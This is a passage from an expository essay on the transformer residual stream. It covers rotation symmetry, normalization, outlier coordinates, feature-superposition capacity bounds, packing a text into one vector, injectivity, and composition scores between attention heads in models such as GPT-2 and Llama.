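- Each output matrix applies the rotation again, and the sum of two rotated vectors is the rotated sum.
- The unembedding undoes the rotation one last time, and the prediction is unchanged.

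Many older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so not every rotation leaves the model unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighboring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

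The function a model computes therefore fixes how its read and write directions relate to one another, but not where any of them points. The relational view would predict this, but it is weaker evidence for that view than it looks. The symmetry shows that the coordinates are conventional, but we can also rotate the axes of a map, and the towns on it are still real. The length of the stream vector and its angle to each read direction are the same in every rotated copy, so someone who thinks the stream is a thing can say that these are its real properties.

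The stream's additive design also restricts the symmetry, which matters for the persistence test. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (Van Nierop, 2024) shows that the same rotation must apply at every layer. Each layer adds its output to a copy of the old stream, so the two must use the same axes. Layers could use different axes only if the copying step included a rotation, which it doesn't in ordinary transformers. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the direction that a head wrote in layer 3 is still present in layer 9. That is a reason to regard the vectors at different depths as states of one item, although it doesn't guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning.

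In the smallest GPT-2, van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters, or 1.3 percent of the total. The rotation of the stream accounts for about 294,000 of these, and similar freedoms inside the attention heads account for the rest.

By the theorem, a rotated copy of a model computes the same function. The theorem does not imply the converse, that two models that behave alike must be rotated copies. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes something close to this converse for models that start from different random weights, based on experiments with small transformers. According to the paper, the activations of such models are the same up to a rotation of the stream, but their weights are not, because different weights inside a component can produce the same output.

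### When a reader responds to the total

For the elimination test, a single neuron is enough to show that the simplest kind of list cannot replace the stream. Let the neuron compute

ReLU(w·x − 1), with w = (1, 1)

where x is the stream and ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Component A writes (1, 0) and component B writes (0, 1). If only A writes, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. If only B writes, the result is again 0. If both write, the stream is (1, 1) and the neuron outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

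Suppose a list gives A's and B's separate effects on the neuron and predicts the neuron's output by adding them. To be right when only A or only B writes, the list must set both effects to 0. It then predicts 0 when both write, but the true output is 1. No other pair of values would work, because the neuron responds to the total.

A defender of the relational view can repair the list by changing what a link delivers. The virtual weights from A and B to the neuron are both 1. The repaired list has the neuron add 1 from A and 1 from B, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. It predicts every case correctly without mentioning the stream. The relation now has several writers on one side, but Barwise and Seligman's account of channels already allows connections among many parts at once.

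The example is also weaker evidence than it seems that the stream is a medium. A neuron with one private wire from A and another from B would behave exactly the same way, and nobody would say that the two wires formed a medium. The example shows only that neurons combine their inputs, which is true of nearly all neural networks.

Private wires and a shared stream differ only when there are many readers, as in the earlier case of three messages sent through two numbers. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that read a stream of 768 numbers. If 768 of these neurons have linearly independent weights, we can calculate the weighted sums of the other 2,304 from theirs. The repaired list reproduces this constraint but doesn't explain it.

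### Normalization

Normalization is a more serious problem for the list. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and a neuron reads the first coordinate. The model first divides the stream by its length, which is 3, so the neuron receives 1. Then another component adds (0, 4) to the stream. The neuron gives no weight to the second coordinate, so the virtual weight between that component and the neuron is zero. But the stream is now (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the component has reduced the neuron's input by 40 percent, to 3/5 = 0.6.

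Elhage and colleagues fold most of normalization into the weights. LayerNorm's subtraction of the average, its learned scale for each coordinate and its learned offset are all fixed operations that neighboring matrices can absorb. The remaining operation, division, scales everything a component reads by the same factor, so they treat it as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through that point. Because this reweighting differs between layers, it is hard to compare the importance of paths that pass through different ones.

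The relational view can accommodate this too, but only with a much longer list of relations. The square of the stream's length is the sum of the dot products of all the writes with one another and with themselves. In the example it is 9 + 16 + 2 × 0 = 25, where the 0 is the dot product of (3, 0) and (0, 4). A list that includes these relations among writers can therefore reproduce the shared scale. At the top of the smallest GPT-2, the stream is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of 156 heads and MLPs, so finding the length this way takes 12,403 dot products at each position, while the model computes it directly from the vector.

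Several researchers have asked whether trained models still need normalization. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reported removing LayerNorm from the smallest GPT-2 by fine-tuning on a small fraction of the original amount of data. Baroni (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to every GPT-2 model. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, removal raised the loss by only 0.03. The data needed for fine-tuning grew more slowly than model size, which suggests that the method could work for larger models.

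In the altered models, direct logit attribution gives each component's exact direct effect on the scores, as the algebra implies once the shared scale is gone. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another, did not become significantly more accurate, possibly because attention and the MLPs are still nonlinear.

Baroni's result shows that a GPT-2 model can do almost as well without the shared scale, but the original models apparently do use it. GPT-2 has some "confidence neurons", which seem to make predictions more or less certain partly by changing the length of the stream, much as the write of (0, 4) did above. Baroni found that these neurons are inactive in the models without normalization.

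### The coordinates that should not have been special

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. If every rotation of the stream were equally good, we would expect trained models to spread their features over all the coordinates instead. A large feature that points in a random direction contributes only about 1/√d of its size to a typical coordinate, or roughly 3 percent in a stream of 1,280 dimensions.

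In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the discrepancy by training a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. As a more general measure, they used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has many extreme values. If no coordinates were special, the numbers in the stream should look like samples from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

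They then tested possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with a version that has a single scale and doesn't subtract the average. The outliers remained and may have become more extreme. They also considered rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations built in learned as well as the original.

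These built-in rotations also helped locate the source of the outliers. One model used the same axes for the computation in every layer but different axes for the stream. Its outliers appeared in the computation's axes, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. When every layer had its own axes, the outliers nearly vanished. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concluded that layers working in the same axes somehow produce the outliers together.

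That left the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, as the most likely cause. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest change in the loss. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's recent size. If the first gradient is (3, 4), SGD's step is proportional to (3, 4) and Adam's is proportional to (1, 1). If we choose axes in which the same gradient is (5, 0), SGD's step has the same direction as before, but Adam's now points along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though that choice doesn't affect the loss. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam as the cause only tentatively, because they had not trained a model without it.

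A later replication did that with a 12-million-parameter model that generates children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

At larger scale, the optimizer does not seem to be the only cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that does not rescale coordinates individually. The outliers persisted, and to eliminate them they also had to give normalization a single scale and add a matrix that mixes the coordinates of the embeddings, which they still trained with Adam. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 in the standard model and 0.04 in the model with all the changes. So a new optimizer is not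 enough under the old normalization, just as new normalization alone was not enough under Adam in the earlier finding. Anything that treats coordinates individually may be able to break the symmetry. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a rival account that traces extreme outliers to weight vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, observed that training with Adam breaks a related symmetry from the first step. This symmetry is inside attention heads, where rotating the two vectors that a head compares in the same way doesn't change the result. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by such a rotation. With Adam, their outputs diverged after one step about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed by tiny random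 errors. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the heads' comparisons differed by 56 percent. With SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs.

The theorem about rotation still holds, although the expectation about trained models failed. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the theorem to remove the outliers by rotating a finished model, which spreads the large values over many coordinates without changing the output. The special coordinates therefore come from training, and the model can compute the same function without them.

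A rotation that is harmless in exact arithmetic can make a large difference to how well a model runs on real hardware, where numbers are rounded. Engineers often store numbers with only four bits to save memory, and one huge value, or outlier, then forces coarse rounding on all the others. With four-bit weights and activations, Park and colleagues' standard model averaged 26.5 on ten benchmarks, and their model without outliers averaged 35.7.

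Guda argued in 2026 for another kind of privilege, one without fixed coordinates. Guda orders the stream's directions around the one that the unembedding assigns to the token the model is about to predict. That direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the stream varies most between prompts. The angle alone is not very surprising, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, but Guda also has evidence from altering running models. Even if the argument holds up, this kind of privilege is compatible with the rotation symmetry, because the unembedding rotates with the stream and the angles between them stay the same.

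### Two ways to draw the computation

The same equations allow two graphs of a transformer. In one, the nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that could read its output. The stream appears only as the edges. Researchers use this graph in automated circuit discovery, where they remove edges one at a time to find a small set that still performs a task. A model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, has 11,611 edges, counting those to and from the embedding and unembedding but ignoring token positions.

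In the other drawing, used by the information flow routes method, the nodes are the states of the stream at each position and depth. The model above has 25 of them per token, one for the embedding and one after each of the 24 attention and MLP steps. Heads and MLPs are edges from one state to another, and a further edge carries each state forward unchanged. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could treat this copying as an "identity attention head" that attends only to its own position, but they kept the stream as a separate term because it "really does have different properties than attention heads".

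Machamer, Darden and Craver diagram a mechanism as A → B → C. In the first graph, the stream belongs to the arrows, while in the second it has its own letters. Both graphs represent the same function, so the algebra does not determine which one shows the real parts.

The two graphs suggest different experiments. Cutting an edge in the graph of components removes a write from what one reader receives, while every other reader still gets it. The model as built can't do this, so the researcher has to compute a separate version of the stream for that reader. Changing a state in the graph of states affects everything that reads the stream from that point on. Altering many edges between components together can reproduce such a change, but a single change to the stream generally can't affect only one reader unless that reader uses a direction that all the others ignore. The graph of components therefore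 allows finer interventions. The graph of states makes the limit on communication easier to see, because each position has only one node between one layer and the next.

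## How much the stream can carry

Elhage and colleagues measured the stream's bandwidth in dimensions. Bandwidth can also mean the number of bits the vector stores, or the number of features later components can read from it separately, and these numbers differ enormously. The stream in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. It can fit more than 10¹⁷ directions that are nearly at right angles, but simple readers can reliably use only a few dozen of them at once.

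### Dimensions and bits

If the stream has d dimensions, components can write up to d independent quantities to it and read them back exactly by linear projection. This limit is the same at any numerical precision.

In pure mathematics, the limit in bits is infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single coordinate could hold a whole library written out after the decimal point. A computer stores each coordinate with a fixed number of bits, b, so a vector holds at most d × b. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, convert this into a limit on the number of tokens, L, that a vector could specify:

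L ≤ (d × b) / log₂(vocabulary size)

A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision could therefore specify about 3,860 tokens.

A running model can't use all of this capacity, because addition loses information too. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format can't represent 257. A small write to a coordinate that already holds a large value can therefore disappear, and it can't be recovered from the stream. This rounding error is noise in Shannon's sense, and it arises in the stored vector itself.

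### How many directions fit

With superposition, more than d features can have their own directions. The mathematics of how many fit is old, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short derivation.

Setting each of a direction's d coordinates at random to +1/√d or −1/√d gives the direction a length of exactly 1. The overlap between two such directions is their dot product, a sum of d terms that are each +1/d or −1/d. The terms average zero and each has variance 1/d², so the sum has variance 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the two directions within about one degree of a right angle.

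Large overlaps are very rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of random terms strays from its average, gives

probability that a pair overlaps by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

With m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below m² exp(−dε²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, some choice of directions has no such pair. That is the case for every m up to

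m = exp(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions if overlaps up to 0.1 are acceptable and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if they can be as large as 0.2. Doubling the width squares both numbers. The formula only guarantees a minimum, and a poor one when ε is small. For ε = 0.05 it gives 13 directions, although 4,096 directions can all be at exact right angles to each other. The guaranteed minimum exceeds 4,096 only when the permitted overlap is above about 0.09.

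These capacities apply to features that the model uses at different times. Features that are often active together are harder to fit, as in the toy models that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained in 2022.

### How many features can be active at once

Suppose that k features are active, each with strength 1, and that a neuron reads one of them along its own direction. The neuron receives 1 from that feature plus an overlap from each of the others. The overlaps have random signs and a typical size of 1/√d, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of

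noise ≈ √(k/d)

With d = 4,096, the noise is about 0.1 times the signal when 41 features are active, 0.5 times when 1,024 are active, and as large as the signal when 4,096 are active. The number of features the model can store, m, does not appear in the formula because inactive features add nothing to the stream. Normalization doesn't help because it rescales the signal and the noise by the same factor.

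The number of stored features matters a little when every reader has to be right at once, because among a million readers some will be unlucky. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that the following width is enough to keep every reader's error below ε, except with probability δ:

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

This calculation assumes no noise from outside the features. If the error is below 0.5, a reader can tell an active feature (1) from an inactive one (0). With a million stored features and a failure rate of one percent, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 features to be active at once. Storing a billion features, a thousand times as many, reduces that number only to 19, about a quarter less. The stream is therefore limited by the number of features active at once rather than the number stored.

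Vompa's guarantee covers a typical input, with directions drawn at random. Garg and colleagues require the readers to be right for every combination of k active features, including the one whose overlaps all add up in the same direction. Keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough, because k of them then add up to less than ε. With ε/k in the formula for directions, the required width grows as k² log m instead of k log m. With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, this construction guarantees correct reading of only four active features. A better arrangement would not help much in general, because Garg and colleagues also prove that any linear readers need a width of at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Adding a bias and an activation function to each reader doesn't change this significantly.

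The right standard for a language model depends on how often unfavorable combinations of features occur. Some features that occur together may have similar directions because the overlap is useful. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", each of which makes the other more likely. The same overlap would be a problem in a text about Christmas in July.

All these numbers are far below the limit in bits. Specifying which 26 of a million features are active takes about 430 bits, less than one percent of the vector's 65,536. Specifying how strongly each one is active would take some more. Readers that each take one weighted sum can't use most of the stream's capacity in bits.

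### How the readers change the limit

In the earlier two-dimensional example, two features had the directions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995), and a reader of the first picked up 0.5 when only the second was present with strength 5. Changing the reader's weights to (1, −0.1005) fixes this without changing the stream. The reader then receives 1 from the first feature and 0.1 − 0.995 × 0.1005 = 0 from the second. Whether a reader picks up another feature depends on the angle between the direction the reader uses and the direction that feature is written along.

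Garg and colleagues show that the direction in which a feature is written can be very different from the direction in which it is read. They construct a set of features whose write directions are all nearly the same, and whose read directions are also nearly the same as one another, yet every reader is accurate. To do this, they add one large shared vector to all the write directions and a different, almost perpendicular one to all the read directions. Someone who saw only the write directions would wrongly conclude that the features could not be told apart. If all the vectors must have length 1, each feature's write and read directions have to be close.

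Readers can also do more than take a weighted sum. In the 2000s, researchers in compressed sensing showed that a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features exactly. One method finds, among all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed vector, the one with the smallest total size. Other methods work in rounds, identifying the feature with the strongest reading, subtracting it, and reading the remainder, which contains less interference. No single neuron can do this, but several layers might. According to Vompa, transformers can in principle run an iterative method like this, so a model could pack features more densely than any one linear reader could separate.

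Even the choice of a neuron's threshold affects how much the stream can carry. *The Ball and the Box*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), considers a separate neuron for every pair of features in the stream. Each neuron should fire only if both of its features are active. It adds its readings of the two features, so without noise the sum is 0, 1 or 2. When 36 of a million features are active, about 36 million pairs have exactly one active member and only 630 have two. The largest error among the 36 million sums is bigger than the largest among the 630, so a threshold of about 1.6 works better than the midpoint of 1.5, because it leaves more room for errors above 1 than for errors below 2.

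According to Li and colleagues' formula, with their adjustment for finite sizes, a stream of 4,096 dimensions can support about 24 active features with the halfway threshold and about 36 with the best one. The vector and its contents are the same in both cases. When the number of stored features (m) vastly exceeds the number of active ones (k), the best threshold reduces the required width by a factor of four, from 8k ln m to 2k ln m.

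Those figures are for getting every neuron right with near certainty. Li and colleagues found that driving the average number of errors to zero takes twice the width in the same limit. The two requirements differ because the neurons share readings. If one feature's reading is far off, every neuron that uses that feature may fail together, so errors come in rare bursts that greatly raise the average. The average number of errors can be calculated from how often each neuron fails, but the chance of having no errors also depends on which readings the neurons share.

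### Computing with overlapping features

A model also has to compute new features from old ones, which has its own limits. The toy models of 2022 did almost no computation. Their performance was measured by average error after a ReLU had removed negative interference, so the results show how many features a network can store with low average error.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, set a stricter standard: a linear reader must recover every feature to within a small error on every input. They construct networks that compute with features in superposition. Each neuron responds when at least two features from its own randomly chosen group are active. A reader checks whether two given features are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose groups contain both. The other features in these groups cause errors, but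 few are active at once, and averaging reduces their effect.

Errors would still build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with an error-correcting layer that rewrites the features with less interference. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as few features are active at once. For d = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because the ignored factors can be large and these networks have no residual stream, since each layer replaces its input.

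Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit by counting the bits needed to specify a computation. If a network computes m′ features, each of which depends on some pair of earlier features, then its weights must record which pairs, and this takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The argument holds for any activation function and still works if the network makes some mistakes. It applies even to reordering features.

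A vector needs a width of only about log m′ to store m′ features, so it can represent exponentially more features than a layer of the same width can compute. The limit Adler and Shavit prove concerns the memory in the weights. A stream could have room for far more features than the surrounding layers could produce, in which case widening the stream alone would not help.

For some tasks, the number of layers limits a transformer more than the width of its stream does. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) considers problems such as tracking the state of a system through a long series of updates. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hard cases only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. If the number of layers can grow, it is enough for it to grow with the logarithm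 of that length. The paper's construction handles sequences of about 107 steps with 32 layers and about 440,000 steps with 80. Because it uses the same layers many times, it repeatedly resets parts of the stream to zero to keep a layer from reading what it wrote on an earlier pass, rather than to free up space.

Communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together, suggests another way to apply the limit in bits, with the lower half of a model as one party and the upper half as the other. If the upper half had to reproduce 5,000 arbitrary tokens from the stream at one position, it would need about 85,000 bits, more than the stream's limit of 65,536. In practice, each token has its own stream, and the upper layers can also attend to the streams at earlier positions. The limit therefore applies only to what the model has to gather at a single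 position.

### Packing a text into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of the capacity in bits a trained model can use. They put a single vector in front of a text, where a token's embedding would normally go, and kept the model's weights fixed. They adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted each token of the text from the vector and the tokens before it. The vector is the first value of the stream at its position, and later positions can read that stream through attention at every layer.

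Given one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99 percent accuracy. The model's knowledge of English accounts for part of this, so Kuratov and colleagues also tested random sequences of words, for which the maximum was 792 tokens. The two results are much closer when measured in bits. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. Each model had its own limit in bits, and could reproduce a text nearly perfectly if its uncertainty about the text without the vector was below that limit.

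In Llama-3.1-8B, this limit is about seven percent of the vector's 65,536 bits. The limit depends heavily on the model. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have streams of 2,048 dimensions, but a single vector conveyed about 790 bits to Pythia and 2,120 to Llama.

The 99 percent accuracy overstates how well the method works, because Kuratov and colleagues supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output instead, and average accuracy at 1,568 tokens fell to 40 percent. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first or second token, and everything after them went wrong. Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time until they could no longer get a perfect result. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 1,438 tokens on average.

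They also removed upper layers from several models and briefly retrained what was left. The more layers a model kept, the more text it could recover from one vector. This is strong evidence that the reader limits capacity, since removing layers does not make the vector narrower. Capacity also increased with model width, so the vector's size matters too.

The method used to write the vector can limit capacity just as much. *GradMem* (2026) describes a faster method that adjusts the vector in only two steps. With this method, one vector was enough for about 32 tokens in Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Kuratov and colleagues reached 1,024 in the same model by long optimization. The vector can also be added at a higher layer. *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (2026) reports that the unmodified model regenerates a stored sentence when one optimized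 vector is added to the stream at a single layer and position.

The packing results show what the stream can be made to carry, which may be very different from what heads and MLPs write to it. They don't show that models ordinarily put a thousand tokens' worth of content in one stream. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a packed vector in front of a text, the model almost entirely lost its ability to answer questions by generating text, even though the original text was still there. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the ability. Tarasov and colleagues concluded that a packed vector can work by "brittle steering" and need not contain information that the model can use flexibly. Craver and colleagues would have a similar reservation, since they require an intervention to stay within the range of normal operation.

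### Different texts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position. This appears to show that the stream loses no information.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is built from smooth operations, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making one head attend to the first token at which they differ. They then show that gradient descent cannot compress the distribution of starting weights into that set, so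 the probability that the two vectors coincide remains zero after training.

They also looked for collisions in six models and found none among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs. The smallest distance between two vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Their algorithm perfectly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2, but it used the vectors at every position of a layer. Recovering a whole prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they gave no efficient way to do it.

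The theorem concerns real numbers, which have unlimited precision. With 16 bits per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates can take at most 2^65,536 combinations, and prompts longer than about 3,860 tokens outnumber them. Models now accept much longer prompts, so some different prompts must produce the same stored vector. Random tests are unlikely to find such a collision because there are so many combinations, but lower precision makes finding one easier. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

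More importantly for bandwidth, two vectors can differ in ways that are of no use to the model. A gap of 0.001 is enough for an algorithm that compares exact values, but a neuron that reads one direction through interference of 0.1 would miss it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls it an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions the model uses for prediction. Injectivity therefore counts against the idea that a crowded stream must destroy information, but it doesn't establish whether later components can access that information.

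### Do many neurons make bandwidth scarce?

The noise formula makes it possible to test the inference from 2021, when Elhage and colleagues compared the neurons in half of a 50-layer model with the stream's dimensions and found a ratio of 100 to 1. Let p be the fraction of these neurons that are active on a given token, and suppose that each active neuron writes its own random direction with equal strength. Then k = 100 × d × p, and a reader's noise is

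√(k/d) = √(100p) = 10√p

The width of the stream cancels out. If one percent of the neurons are active, the noise is as large as the signal and the stream is badly overcrowded. If one in 400 is active, the noise is half the signal, and if one in 10,000 is active, it is a tenth. The same ratio of neurons to dimensions can therefore produce severe crowding or almost none.

The number of independent signals matters just as much. If 4,000 active neurons write along only 40 different directions, about 100 neurons to each, then later layers have to separate only 40 signals. Training may also give the features that most often occur together directions with little overlap, which would reduce the noise below the estimate for random directions. Finally, interference along a direction matters only if a later layer reads that direction accurately and an error there affects the output.

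So the inference fails without measurements of how many separate things the stream holds while a model runs, although its conclusion may be true. Elhage and colleagues were right that depth makes crowding worse. By the formula, if every layer adds 100 new active features and nothing removes them, a stream of 4,096 dimensions has noise of about 0.16 after one layer and 0.78 after 25. Noise grows with the square root of the number of active features, so removing half of them would lower it by only 29 percent.

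### Whose limit is it?

The number of dimensions and the number of bits depend only on the stream and the number format used to store it. The number of readable features also depends on the readers. In the examples above, the same 4,096 numbers gave a count of 4, 24, 26 or 36, which varied with the readers' thresholds and how often they had to be right.

Shannon's definition of capacity assumes the best possible transmitter and receiver, so it depends only on the channel. By that definition, the stream's capacity is the number of bits it can carry after rounding, and current models use far less. When interpretability researchers say that bandwidth is scarce, they usually have in mind readers that take a single weighted sum, so their "bandwidth" depends on the kind of reader as well as the stream. Many ordinary capacities also depend on how the channel is used. For example, the number of cars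 per hour that a road can carry depends on the number of lanes and how closely drivers follow one another.

This is some support for the view that the stream is only a relation, and the mathematics of the lower bound supports it further. Garg and colleagues prove their bound using the table of links from every feature's write direction to every feature's reader, rather than the vector itself. The entries should be close to 1 where a feature meets its own reader and close to 0 everywhere else. They show that such a table needs many independent rows, which a narrow model cannot provide. The whole proof concerns these direct links, which on the relational view are all there is to the stream.

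But the table cannot have more than d independent rows, because every link passes through the same d numbers. Width also appears in every formula for linear reading, whatever thresholds the readers use, and doubling it roughly doubles the number of features that can be active on a typical input. The readers determine how much of the medium they can use, but its width limits them all together.

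## What the weights show about who can write to whom

Most of the capacity estimates above assume that features lie in random directions. In a trained model, the weights fix the directions each component reads from and writes to, so researchers can compute how well one component's write directions match another's read directions without running the model. For most pairs of heads, the match differs from chance, though usually by less than words such as "coupled" and "avoidant" suggest.

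### A score for two components

The virtual weights between two components are the product RW, where W is the earlier component's output matrix and R is the later one's input matrix. (For a head, W is the combined matrix that turns what the head reads at another position into what it writes.) Elhage and colleagues reduced this product to a single number, the composition score:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

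The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of R and W keeps the score between 0 and 1, and doubling either component's weights doesn't change the score.

Wang applies the same formula to neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, calls it the coupling coefficient, and shows that its square is a weighted average:

C² = sum over all k and l of pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

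Here qₗ is the share of the writer's squared strength that lies along its l-th output direction, pₖ is the reader's share along its k-th input direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two. A writer with strength 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second has shares of 0.9 and 0.1. A reader that uses only the first coordinate gets a squared score of 0.9, and one that uses only the second gets 0.1.

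The same formula gives the chance level. As in the capacity estimates, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of these squared cosines. In GPT-2 small, that is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

Two components can score highly only if their match is concentrated in a few directions. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions with equal strength, their squared score is 1/64. If a reader and a writer both use all d dimensions of the stream equally, their squared score is 1/d, the same as chance, even though the reader receives everything the writer writes. The score therefore measures how selectively two components match, not how much information could pass between them.

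### Queries, keys and values

A head reads the stream in three ways. It projects the stream to a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to, and compares them to set its attention weights. It then uses those weights to average a third set of projections, the values. An earlier write can therefore change where the head attends, through its queries or keys, or what it moves, through its values. Each of the three routes has its own composition score.

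Copying a repeated phrase uses the key route. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry". An early head, called a previous-token head, writes at "Potter" that the preceding word was "Harry". A later head, called an induction head, reads this into its key at "Potter". That key matches the head's query at the second "Harry", so the head copies "Potter" as the likely next word.

### Narrow channels between known heads

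Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels between heads of GPT-2 small that earlier research had shown to interact. One group of these heads helps complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A "mover head" copies a name from the text. "Inhibition heads" lower its attention to the repeated name, relying on "duplicate-token heads" to detect the repetition.

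Heads that interact didn't reliably get higher ordinary composition scores than random ones. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In one inhibition head, a single part matched the mover head's queries five standard deviations better than the average part did. Two parts of a duplicate-token head also stood out in how well they matched the inhibition heads' values. No part stood out for the keys through which an induction head reads from a previous-token head, even though that link is well established.

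To test the query channel, they removed the best-matching part from one inhibition head at a time. The mover head's preference for attending to the correct name usually fell by 7 to 14 percent, although removing the part from one of the four heads had little effect. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along that part's output direction and varied the vector's size and sign. At one end of the range the mover head attended less to the first name, and at the other end it attended less to the second, whichever names these were. Random heads and other parts of the same heads did not have this effect. The channel thus carries a position in the sentence, and the name itself is carried some other way.

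Interventions on a subspace can be misleading about what it normally does, so as a further check Merullo and colleagues transferred the contents of the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This cut the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5 percent and switched its answer in 35 percent of cases. The directions found from the weights needed no optimization, yet did nearly as well as one that other researchers had optimized for this purpose, which achieved 111.5 and 45.1 percent.

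A second task showed how a channel can run out of capacity. The model reads a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the strengths of three parts of the inhibition heads, treating the strengths as coordinates in a three-dimensional space. Different regions of this space directed the mover head to different items, but at around nine or ten items the regions became small and began to break up. Choosing the region that suited the correct answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 percent, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy for four.

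This is direct evidence that bandwidth is scarce in a three-dimensional channel, but not in the whole 768-dimensional stream. The model could fail at long lists while hundreds of other dimensions had unused capacity. A wider stream would help only if training also gave these heads a wider channel.

### A map of every pair

Wang scored every possible connection in seven models before choosing any behavior to explain. The models belong to the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families and have up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 633 million candidate connections and the largest Pythia model tested has about 134 billion, nearly all of them between neurons.

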